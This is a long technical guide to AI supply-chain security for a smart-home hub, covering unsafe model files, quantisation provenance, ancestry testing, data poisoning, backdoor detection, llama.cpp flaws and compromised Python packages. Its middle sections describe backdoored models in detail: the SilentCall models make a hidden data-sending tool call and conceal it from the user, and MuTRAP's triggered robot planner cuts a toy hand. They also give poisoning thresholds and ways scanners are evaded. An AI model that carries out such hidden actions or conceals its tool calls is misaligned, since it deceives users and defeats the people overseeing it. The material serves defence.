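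A clean scan is weaker evidence of a model file's safety than it seems. Most scanners compare the functions that a file imports with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. *PickleBall* (2025) describes test files that got past two scanners, one that reads files and one that runs them and monitors what they do. The second scanner recognised one of the files, but only after the harmful command had run. Pradhan and colleagues tried three new attacks on ten scanners and four model-sharing sites, and every scanner and site missed some test files. One attack evaded the scanners 63% of the time. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is on by default and is meant to block such files.

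The safest rule for the hub is to accept only formats that contain data and no code. If the publisher offers only pickle, an engineer can load the file once on an isolated machine with no network connection and no passwords, save the weights as safetensors, and then wipe the machine. Most people who adapt a model don't convert it. Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 fine-tuned versions of one flagged text classifier, and only four had moved to safetensors.

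### When the file changes

Converting the detector to safetensors removes the risk of hidden code, but it also changes the file's hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers the file. Fine-tuning the detector, which means training it further on the maker's own pictures, has the same effect. So does *quantising* the fine-tuned model, which means storing each weight at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on a cheap chip.

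The maker can extend the record by writing and signing an entry for every change. In this table, each letter stands for a hash of the complete set of files.

| Step | Input | What the maker records | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | – | Publisher, revision, result of the signature check | A |
| Convert | A | Converter and its version | B |
| Fine-tune | B | Training code, settings, hash of the new pictures | C |
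| Quantise | C | Tool, build settings, precision of each layer, hash of any calibration data | D |

An assessor who finds D in the firmware can follow the entries back to A and the publisher's signature. The assessor can also check some of the steps by repeating them. Converting A again with the same converter should produce exactly B. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, so there the assessor mostly has to trust the maker's account.

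Outsiders can seldom check quantisation by repeating it, although it is arithmetic on fixed numbers and ought to be repeatable. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Most GGUF files are quantised, often by someone other than the person who trained the model. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories, but none recorded enough about the software build for someone else to repeat the quantisation under the researchers' rules.

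The build matters because the tool, llama.cpp, stores weights in small blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, this rounding difference can change which one the tool picks, and therefore the stored weights. Two people can therefore produce different files from the same model without either of them tampering with it.

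Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. Using only the model cards, they matched one. When they added the precision used for each layer and the right compiler setting, they matched seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm chip. They used the publisher's own calibration data throughout, because when they recomputed one calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original. The record therefore needs the hash of the calibration data as well as a description.

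A quantiser's signature on the finished file proves who made it, but not that the file is a faithful copy of the original, since a dishonest quantiser can also sign a backdoored version. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, up to about two million small malicious edits could pass as ordinary differences between builds. Liu and Tsai used a few well-chosen edits to make the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

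One compiler setting made the files tested with the current release identical on both kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. With that setting on, any edit changes the hash. It was still off by default in September 2026, so a maker that uses llama.cpp has to turn it on.

Even an exact match can't catch one attack, in which a full-precision model behaves well until someone quantises it. Researchers have built such models. The quantisation is done correctly and an assessor can reproduce it exactly, but the resulting model is malicious. The maker should therefore do its own quantisation instead of downloading someone else's version. It should also run its final evaluations on D, the file that will be in the product, because good results on A don't carry over to D.

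### Testing a model's ancestry

Many models arrive with no record of their origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 29.6% of Hugging Face models name the model they came from. Some of the rest have no parent model, but others do, and a device maker would want to know which model it is because a flaw in the parent may also be in the descendant.

A model's weights are good evidence of its ancestry. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained separately from scratch. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares samples of the weights, which means downloading 100 to 300 MB for a model of about 15 GB. In a test of 15 models against 8 possible parents, it identified the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among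 the 8, and it reported no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. It also worked on a quantised copy of the language model Mistral-7B, which scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 21 public models, identifying every related pair among the 210 possible pairs.

Somebody who wants to hide a model's parent can reorder its internal units, which changes the weight files but not the model's behaviour. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by comparing products of weights. Many networks are built from blocks that compute a correction and add it to their input. For each block, the method multiplies the matrix that leads out of the hidden units by the matrix that leads in, M = W_out × W_in, and reordering the units leaves M unchanged. Part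 of M resembles the identity matrix in every trained network of this kind, related or not, so the method subtracts it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder R is specific to one training run. The score is the average similarity of R across matching blocks, and it is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. It correctly classified all 45 test pairs of small language models and distinguished 3 relatives of Llama 2 from 7 models that only share its design.

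These tests can show that two models share an ancestor, but Thakur and Khoury's test can't show which came first. The tests also miss *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's answers, because the new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can identify a parent only if it is among the 37 base models in its database, and they warn that a determined adversary may defeat it. All of these results on public models concern language models, so a maker can't assume that the same thresholds would work for a small person detector.

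A similarity score also needs a baseline for comparison. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until somebody compared it with the figures for unrelated models, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7.

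The maker has no access to the weights of the rented language model, so it could only test the outputs, which gives weaker evidence than examining the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the fact that a fine-tuned model's answers tend to stay close to its parent's. *Stemma* (2026) points out that the signals used by earlier methods can shift with the prompt or with further training, and proposes comparing broader patterns of decisions instead. *TokenPrint* (2026) found that similarity between outputs follows relatedness across 32 models, but does not claim to establish exact provenance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they are expensive to run and need the original developer's training data, which a maker of kitchen hubs is unlikely to get.

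## Protecting training data and detecting poisoned models

A model's ancestry shows whose weights it started from, but not what data those weights were trained on. The photographs of people in yellow caps could have reached the hub's person detector by several routes, only some of which the maker controls.

- Public web data: the detector's original publisher may have collected pictures from websites, and language models learn mostly from web text. Anyone who can edit a page or upload a photograph can contribute.
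- Bought or labelled datasets: a data company supplies the pictures and its workers mark the people in them. A worker who leaves some people unmarked can poison the set without altering a single picture.
- Fine-tuning sets: these are the few thousand pictures of kitchens and hallways that the maker uses to adapt the detector. Outside contractors often collect such data.
- Recordings from customers' homes: when an owner taps "that wasn't a person", the hub may send the clip back as a new training example. Someone who controls many hubs could send thousands of false corrections.
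- Federated learning: each hub trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights. This is good for privacy, but it means that the maker never sees the data.

ETSI requires developers to check and clean their data, and to do so again whenever they revise a model in response to customer feedback. With federated learning, the maker can check only the weight changes.

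### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Suppose the last stage of the person detector adds up its evidence like this:

score = −2 + 5 × person + w × cap

Here *person* is 1 if the earlier stages have found a human shape and 0 otherwise, and *cap* does the same for a yellow cap. The weight *w* starts at 0. The detector converts the score into a probability that somebody is there, 1 / (1 + e^−score). During training, the computer compares this probability with the picture's label and changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input.

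An ordinary photograph of a person scores 3, which is a probability of 95%. It is labelled "person", so the error is small, and *w*, the weight on *cap*, doesn't change because *cap* is 0. A poisoned photograph also starts at 95% but is labelled "nobody", so the error is large, and training lowers the weights on both *person* and *cap*. Thousands of ordinary photographs raise the weight on *person* again, but nothing raises *w*, so it keeps falling. Once *w* reaches −6, a person in a yellow cap scores −3, a probability of 5%, while everyone else still gets 95%.

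A real detector spreads this effect over many weights, but the result is the same. Attackers choose rare triggers because correctly labelled examples would counteract the poisoning. If the dataset contained many correctly labelled people in yellow caps, those pictures would push *w* back up. A wake-word model can learn a trigger in the same way from recordings of an unusual tone labelled as the wake phrase. A television advertisement containing the tone would then make the hub start recording.

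Researchers often use triggers that are harder to see than a cap. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) uses eight on small pictures, including a 3 × 3 patch in one corner, a single bright pixel, faint noise and a slight warp. A burglar would struggle to produce most of these through the hub's camera. The set also includes a "clean-label" attack, in which every poisoned picture has the correct label. For the hub, these could be photographs of empty hallways with a yellow cap on a hook, correctly labelled "nobody".

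In a backdoored language model, the part that recognises the trigger can be separate from the part that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch, so a defender who disables one of them may leave the backdoor working.

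### How many examples an attacker needs

Larger training datasets may not make poisoning attacks harder, because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs appears to stay nearly constant. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights.

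The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained each combination three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

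The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers counted it as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50. The trigger caused rises of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Smaller experiments gave the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This fits the cap example, in which clean pictures without caps never change *w*. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, however many clean steps come in between.

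The study has limits that matter for a device maker. The researchers left open whether a backdoor that triggers more complex behaviour than writing gibberish would need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, although that may not be difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that model developers collect.

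*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to run commands on a user's computer. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one, except that the date in the context was in 2026 and the model made an extra tool call that sent data to the attacker. The model's reply to the user stayed the same, so the training also taught it not to mention the extra call. The fine-tuned models made this call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. The original models, given the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

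A model with this kind of backdoor could switch on the kitchen light and unlock the front door in the same turn while the speaker announces only the light, so the household would have no reason to check the door.

Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But the attack needed more of them. It never worked reliably with fewer than 750, and success became common from about 1,000. Makers therefore shouldn't treat 250 as a safe limit or a universal threshold. Near the threshold, the result depended on luck. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training errors, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A maker therefore can't tell from a normal-looking training run that the data was clean.

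Too much poisoned data also makes the attack much easier to notice. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models also made the malicious call on many ordinary requests.

### Trigger words in a robot's planner

Researchers at Binghamton University put a backdoor into a system that plans household tasks for robots, without changing its language model. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), their paper accepted for a 2026 robotics conference, assumes that the model runs on a server the attacker can't alter. The robot's developer adapts the model with a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of learned numbers that the system places before each request. The attacker either supplies the soft prompt's training data or trains it. A hub maker could therefore use a clean language model and still end up with a backdoored soft prompt.

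The attack has two stages. First, the attacker's program searches the model's vocabulary for made-up words that are especially good at producing the harmful plan. One of these was "herical". Then the attacker adds the trigger words to a portion of the training tasks, in most experiments 10%, and trains the soft prompt to minimise the sum of two errors:

error = error(ordinary request → ordinary plan) + error(request with trigger → harmful plan)

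The first part keeps the robot useful, and the second installs the backdoor.

The researchers tested the attack on seven open models, the largest with 8 billion weights. With a trigger present, the attack success rate was 97.3% to 100%. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans contained none of the harmful steps. The success rate counts individual steps, so a plan that includes finding and picking up a knife but not cutting anyone still scores two-thirds. Because the averages are so close to 100%, most plans must have included every harmful step.

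Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. In a household simulator, the models' average success rate on ordinary tasks was about the same before and after the attack. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. Llama 2's success rate at "work on computer" fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its rate at "watch TV" rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer would need to compare the planner with a clean copy to notice either change.

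When the attacker picked ten triggers by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. This fell to 2.5% with ten triggers from the vocabulary search. Testing a model with random words could therefore expose poisoning that uses hand-picked triggers, but would probably miss it if the triggers came from the search.

The researchers also ran the attack on a real robot arm. Told to "serve apple herical", it put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes a similar demonstration with the trigger "CF". In both cases someone had to include the trigger in the request, which a guest could do by speaking to the hub. Al Nahian and colleagues tested only household tasks and open models, and they left defences to later work.

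Members of the same group then tried using a second language model to judge whether a plan was safe. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary household plans with harmful steps inserted, sometimes far apart. One plan was to pour detergent into a glass and later empty the glass into a coffee maker. When the judge read the whole plan at once, it caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, depending on which of six models was used. At least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful.

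Judging one step at a time helped the weaker models but made some of the stronger ones too suspicious. The share of Grok-3-mini's alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%, and some judges objected when the robot merely approached a rubbish bin. These judges have the advantage of not needing to know the trigger, but even the best one missed about one harmful plan in 22, which is too many for it to be a front door's only protection.

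### What a random check can find

Suppose the maker buys 100,000 labelled pictures, of which 250 are poisoned, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. Each picture they draw has a 99.75% chance of being clean. The chance that all 1,000 are clean is:

(1 − 250 / 100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

With the same 250 poisoned pictures in a larger dataset, the check soon becomes almost useless.

| Pictures in the dataset | Chance that checking 1,000 misses all 250 | Pictures to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
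|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8% | about 1,200 |
| 1 million | 78% | about 12,000 |
| 10 million | 97.5% | about 120,000 |

The reviewers have to check about 1.2% of the dataset whatever its size, because the attacker's 250 poisoned pictures don't increase with it. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned picture they check. If they recognise only half, the 8% becomes 29%. They would probably recognise none of the clean-label pictures, since those have no wrong label to notice.

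Checking each contractor's pictures separately is much more efficient. If one contractor supplied 5,000 of the pictures, including all 250 poisoned ones, then 5% of that contractor's pictures are poisoned, and a random sample of 60 from that contractor has a 95% chance of including at least one. The maker can do this only if it knows which contractor supplied each picture.

### Records, access and filtering

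ETSI requires developers to document where they got public training data, how they obtained it and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. Its reason is that people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. These records can't reveal an unreported attack, but if a photo-sharing site announces that an intruder replaced pictures on it between 3 and 9 March, a maker can use them to find out the same day whether its detector was trained on those pictures. The maker should also store a hash of each picture, because the page at that address may have changed since.

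Access controls limit who can add or change training data. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, where each person and program has only the permissions they need. Non-public training data must stay inside those environments. These controls make it harder for an intruder or an unrelated employee to slip in 250 poisoned pictures, but they don't stop a contractor whose job is to supply pictures from doing so.

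Removing repeated items (deduplication) stops an attacker from adding 250 copies of one poisoned picture to the training data, but the attacker can get around it by making each item different. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues had varying openings and random gibberish, so a filter that removes only exact copies would have kept them.

Outlier filters look for items unlike the rest. They will probably remove documents full of random tokens, but are less likely to catch the SilentCall conversations, which differed from clean ones by a date and one tool call. A photograph of someone in a yellow cap isn't unusual either. A more advanced filter runs the training pictures through the finished detector and compares the internal activity each one produces. Among the pictures labelled "nobody", those that contain people in caps may form a separate group. The maker can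 do this with pictures it bought, but not with a downloaded model whose training data it doesn't have.

### Weight changes from customers' hubs

In basic federated learning, the maker's server averages the changes it receives and applies the result to the shared model. Suppose 100 hubs take part in a round and an attacker controls one. The attacker wants to move the cap weight *w* from 0 to −6. The other 99 hubs have no yellow caps in their training data, so they send 0 for that weight. The attacker's hub sends −600, so the average change is −6 and the backdoor is in place after one round.

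*Robust aggregation* combines the changes in a way that limits the effect of extreme values. If the server takes the median for each weight instead of the average, the result here is 0 and the attack fails. The server can also cap each hub's contribution. With a cap of 0.05 per round, the attacker's hub moves the average by 0.0005 each round, so reaching −6 would take 12,000 rounds.

But an attacker with ten of the 100 hubs would need only 1,200 rounds, and one with more than half would also control the median. After a cloud flaw like SharkNinja's, an attacker might have far more than ten. A real backdoor is also spread over many weights, so each change can be small enough to look normal. Tightening the limits to catch it would make the server discard useful changes from unusual homes too. For example, a household with a wheelchair user or very dim lighting may send changes that look odd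 but would improve the detector.

Some federated systems encrypt the model changes that hubs send, so that the server sees only their sum. This protects customers' privacy but stops the maker from comparing the hubs' individual changes or taking their median. For a hub that controls a lock, it would be safer to train the detector centrally, on recordings that customers have agreed to share and staff have checked, unless the maker has a strong reason to do otherwise.

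### Searching the finished model

A maker that can't inspect the training data can look for a backdoor in the model. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme on detecting such backdoors in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, provided there are similar models for comparison. In large models, the signs become too faint to find. *Trigger inversion* starts with a suspect behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. For the person detector, a program would take photographs of people and keep adjusting a small patch until the detector reports nobody in any photograph with the patch added. If a very small patch is enough, the detector may have a backdoor.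 This method takes much more computing, but it was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions.

A detector can also have such a weakness without an attacker planting it. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural" Trojans for shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. The search can't always distinguish these from planted backdoors. This hardly matters for the hub, because a small sticker that hides a burglar is a fault whether the weakness was planted or accidental.

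The programme's results are fairly encouraging for a small person detector, but they don't automatically apply to the wake-word model, because methods that worked on one kind of data often failed on another until the teams adapted them. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem because there are too many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract ideas.

Work on language models has since made some progress. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs of a backdoor. Poisoned models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted with certain formatting markers. They react to the trigger almost regardless of the surrounding text, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects the repeated text, tests pieces of it and ranks the likely triggers.

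*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft found it harder to reconstruct triggers for backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code. An attacker can also train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger, which weakens the third sign.

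The first sign isn't always present either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence that a backdoored model of their own had memorised its poisoned data. Their method takes a model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect's internal activity. The copy never sees the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of other prompts and add up the differences between them at each layer:

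difference(prompt) = Σ over layers ‖activity of copy − activity of suspect‖

Prompts near the trigger should produce the largest differences. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, a version of the method that compares only the direction of the activity scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed code word, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a nonsense word like "herical". A person also has to read the top-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common.

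Another recent method searches a fine-tuned model's weights for the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested it with six trigger phrases, such as "Marble cascade:", on a model with 360 million weights. The method recovered part of the trigger in all six cases with two of its reference settings. With a third, it recovered part of the trigger in only four cases and returned a word from a harmless decoy phrase in the other two.

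A scanner can also fail by flagging clean models. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), an existing backdoor scanner called BAIT flagged every clean code-writing model it examined. Even a much better scanner can raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, and a scanner caught 88% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore a good reason to choose another model, but weak evidence of wrongdoing by the publisher.

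Ordinary tests on examples held out from training seldom include the trigger. On 18 standard benchmarks, the average scores of the poisoned 8-billion-weight SilentCall models were within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. Testers who set the clock forward to 2026 would have found this backdoor immediately. The hub's maker should therefore vary things that its normal tests hold constant, including dates, clothing, accents, background sounds and odd words in requests, although this will find only the triggers that testers think to try.

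Pallakonda and colleagues found that making the model choose its words more randomly can also expose a backdoor. At one such setting, a poisoned model made the malicious call on 1.28% of requests without the trigger. An attacker could roughly halve that rate with further training. The tester also has to recognise the call as malicious, which is easier when testing a hub with a dozen tools than an assistant that can run any command on a computer.

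Checking each tool call as the model made it gave the best results. The monitor caught every use of the one malicious command tested and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. At that rate, a household that makes 50 requests a day would get nearly one false alarm a day. But the monitor doesn't need the model's weights, which neither the hub's maker nor Microsoft's scanner can examine if the language model is rented.

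### Removing a backdoor

If the maker finds a backdoor, training the detector a little more on clean pictures may not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed the data. Earlier work at Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. More specialised methods do better in some tests, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

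Retraining from a clean snapshot is more reliable. The maker goes back to a copy of the weights and data from before the poisoned pictures arrived, removes everything from the pictures' source and trains again. ETSI recommends that companies be able to restore a known good state, which for a model requires dated copies of both the weights and the data. The maker also needs its collection records to find out when the poisoning began. If the backdoor was already in the weights the maker downloaded, every snapshot contains it, and the maker needs a different model.

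## Managing libraries, runtimes and hosted model services

Replacing a poisoned person detector doesn't change the software that runs it, and outsiders wrote most of that software too. A library can be safe when the hub ships, but a year later it may have a known flaw or a malicious contributor. The maker therefore needs to know where each dependency came from and how it can change.

| Dependency | What it does for the hub | How it can change |
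|---|---|---|
| Inference runtime | Loads weights and runs the models | New release from its developers |
| Chip maker's drivers and compiler | Translate the person detector into instructions for the hub's AI chip | New release, often without source code |
| Audio and image decoders | Turn compressed sound and pictures into plain numbers | New release |
| Agent framework | Assembles the context and passes on tool calls, in the cloud service | New release, or a change in any package it uses |
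| Tool connectors | Link tool calls to the calendar, lights and lock | New release, or a change at the calendar company |
| Build tools | Compile, scan and package the firmware | Often an automatic download at every build |
| Hosted language model | Interprets requests | The AI company replaces it on its own servers |

The chip maker's software is the hardest to inspect. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that precompiled binaries for AI hardware may contain compromised code. A small hub maker can do little more than record the binaries' hashes and get the chip maker to commit to security fixes in the contract.

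### Why a model file is untrusted input

An attacker can use a model file to take over the program that opens it, even if the file contains only data. The file starts with a description of its contents, including how many numbers it holds and in what shape, and the runtime uses that description to calculate how much memory to set aside.

Suppose a runtime stores sizes as 32-bit whole numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0. A malicious file declares 1,073,741,825 weights of 4 bytes each. The true size is 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the runtime's multiplication wraps round to 4. The runtime sets aside 4 bytes, copies in far more from the file, and overwrites the memory next to them. If that memory held the address of a function the program was about to run, the attacker can choose what runs instead.

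llama.cpp, the quantisation tool whose files proved so hard to reproduce, is also a popular runtime for language models, and it had a flaw of this type. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, its file loader could reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end. The developers had already fixed a similar bug in the same source file but had missed some places.

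The text in a model file can be dangerous too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* describes a Python package built on llama.cpp that processed a model file's chat template without restricting what the template could do, so the template could run code.

Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* sensibly treats models as complex formats that need careful handling, but lets developers assume that a model is as safe as Chrome's other code if Chrome can verify its provenance. On the hub, that assumption would cover a detector that arrived in signed firmware, but not the speech and pictures that the detector and the wake-word model process, because anyone in the kitchen can supply those.

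### The ten llama.cpp flaws

Suppose the maker adds a small language model to the hub and runs it with llama.cpp, so that the lights and heating keep working when the internet is down. In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (2026), they concentrated on places where one part of a program passes memory to another, because one part may assume that an object still exists after the other has deleted it.

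| Where | Number | Types of flaw | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample code for Android apps | 4 | Size calculation that wraps round; memory released by the wrong method or while still in use; missing check for an empty pointer | App crashes, or attacker's code runs inside the app |
| Core library | 3 | Size calculation that wraps round; writing or reading past the end of a buffer | Corrupted memory, leaked memory addresses, possibly attacker's code |
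| Requests to the built-in server | 3 | Reading before the start of a buffer; two uses of memory after its release | Server crashes, possibly attacker's code |

The two most severe flaws involve the server's option to unload the model after a quiet period, which a device with little memory might well use. When a request arrives, a worker thread (one of several tasks running at once) checks that the model is loaded and starts reading the request. If the request is long, the main thread may meanwhile classify the server as idle and release the model's memory. The attacker sends other requests containing about 17,800 characters each, close to the size of the released object, so that one of them occupies the freed memory. The worker then follows an address written by the attacker as if it belonged to the model's vocabulary.

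Tokarev and Itach got this far in about one of every 100 attempts and stopped there. To run their own code, they would still have had to find the program in memory and build a convincing fake object. The official record describes the flaw as allowing remote code execution, which they didn't demonstrate, though it is reasonable to plan for. They did achieve code execution in the Android sample, by a similar route.

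Some of the other flaws are much harder to reach. The one described in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* leaks memory addresses into a log, but an attacker needs write access to the folder of saved conversations to exploit it. However, someone exploiting the server flaw would still need such addresses.

The fixes are ordinary programming. Developers have to check a multiplication before using the result as a size, release memory by the right method, and prevent a thread from deleting an object that other threads are still using. Getting the fixes into llama.cpp was harder. Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw in July 2025, and the project closed several of their reports without a fix. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both of the severe server flaws, so the researchers published their own patches. Volunteers maintain llama.cpp on a reasonable-effort basis,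 according to its *Security Policy*, so a company that builds a lock controller on it should expect to do some of the patching itself.

Updates can add flaws as well as fix them. On 17 December 2025, the project replaced the Android sample, which removed three of its four flaws and partly fixed the fourth. Four days later, the project added the idle option and introduced the two severe server flaws with it.

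### Keeping the runtime in a sandbox

A runtime may have more such flaws, so the hub should limit what an attacker gains from one. llama.cpp's policy advises running untrusted models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. It also warns that the libraries that convert pictures and sound for a model vary in security, so those libraries should run in a sandbox too.

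The runtime on the hub only needs to read the weights, receive a picture or text, and return an answer, so it should have no access to the internet, the stored passwords or the lock's radio. The operating system should enforce these limits, because someone who tampers with the runtime can also remove a sandbox that the runtime sets up for itself.

An attacker who takes over a sandboxed runtime can still control what it returns, such as a false report that the hallway is empty or a tool call to unlock the front door. The output check therefore has to run outside the sandbox.

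### Two compromised packages

The llama.cpp flaws were accidental, but attackers have also deliberately added malicious code to popular AI packages by breaking into the systems that publish them.

Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO detectors, distributes its software through PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker first got malicious code into the project's automated build by tampering with its cache, a store of files reused to save time. It also reports that the attacker published the later versions with an old upload token, a kind of password, that nobody had revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the packages installed cryptocurrency-mining software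 and were available for more than 12 hours.

Building releases without a shared cache would have stopped the first two malicious versions, and revoking the token would have stopped the other two. Build attestations helped investigators but would not have protected users on their own. The first two versions had genuine attestations because they came from the project's normal build service. The later two had none, which a careful installer could have noticed.

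On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way, and the hub maker might use it in its cloud service. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the attackers had compromised five days earlier, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They used credentials exposed through Trivy to upload the malicious versions, which collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them. If one of those computers belonged to the hub maker and held its firmware signing key, the attackers could then have signed updates for every hub.

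LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the servers and breaks the time down into stages. An assessor should use the longer window in either case, and LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed over a period of more than five hours.

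The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so nearly half of those installations must have fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its server, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies.

LiteLLM could have prevented the upload by pinning the version of Trivy that its build used, or by replacing its long-lived upload token with *Trusted Publishing*, in which PyPI issues a short-lived credential. The project adopted Trusted Publishing afterwards.

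### Pinning, waiting and rebuilding

The hub maker can control when other people's code enters its build system, even though it can't secure theirs. It can pin libraries to exact versions, as it does with a downloaded model. A *lock file* does this for every package in a project, including the packages that other packages need, and records a hash for each. PyPI points out that a list of names and version numbers isn't a lock file, because it has no hashes. The maker should also lock its build tools, since the LiteLLM attack began with a build tool.

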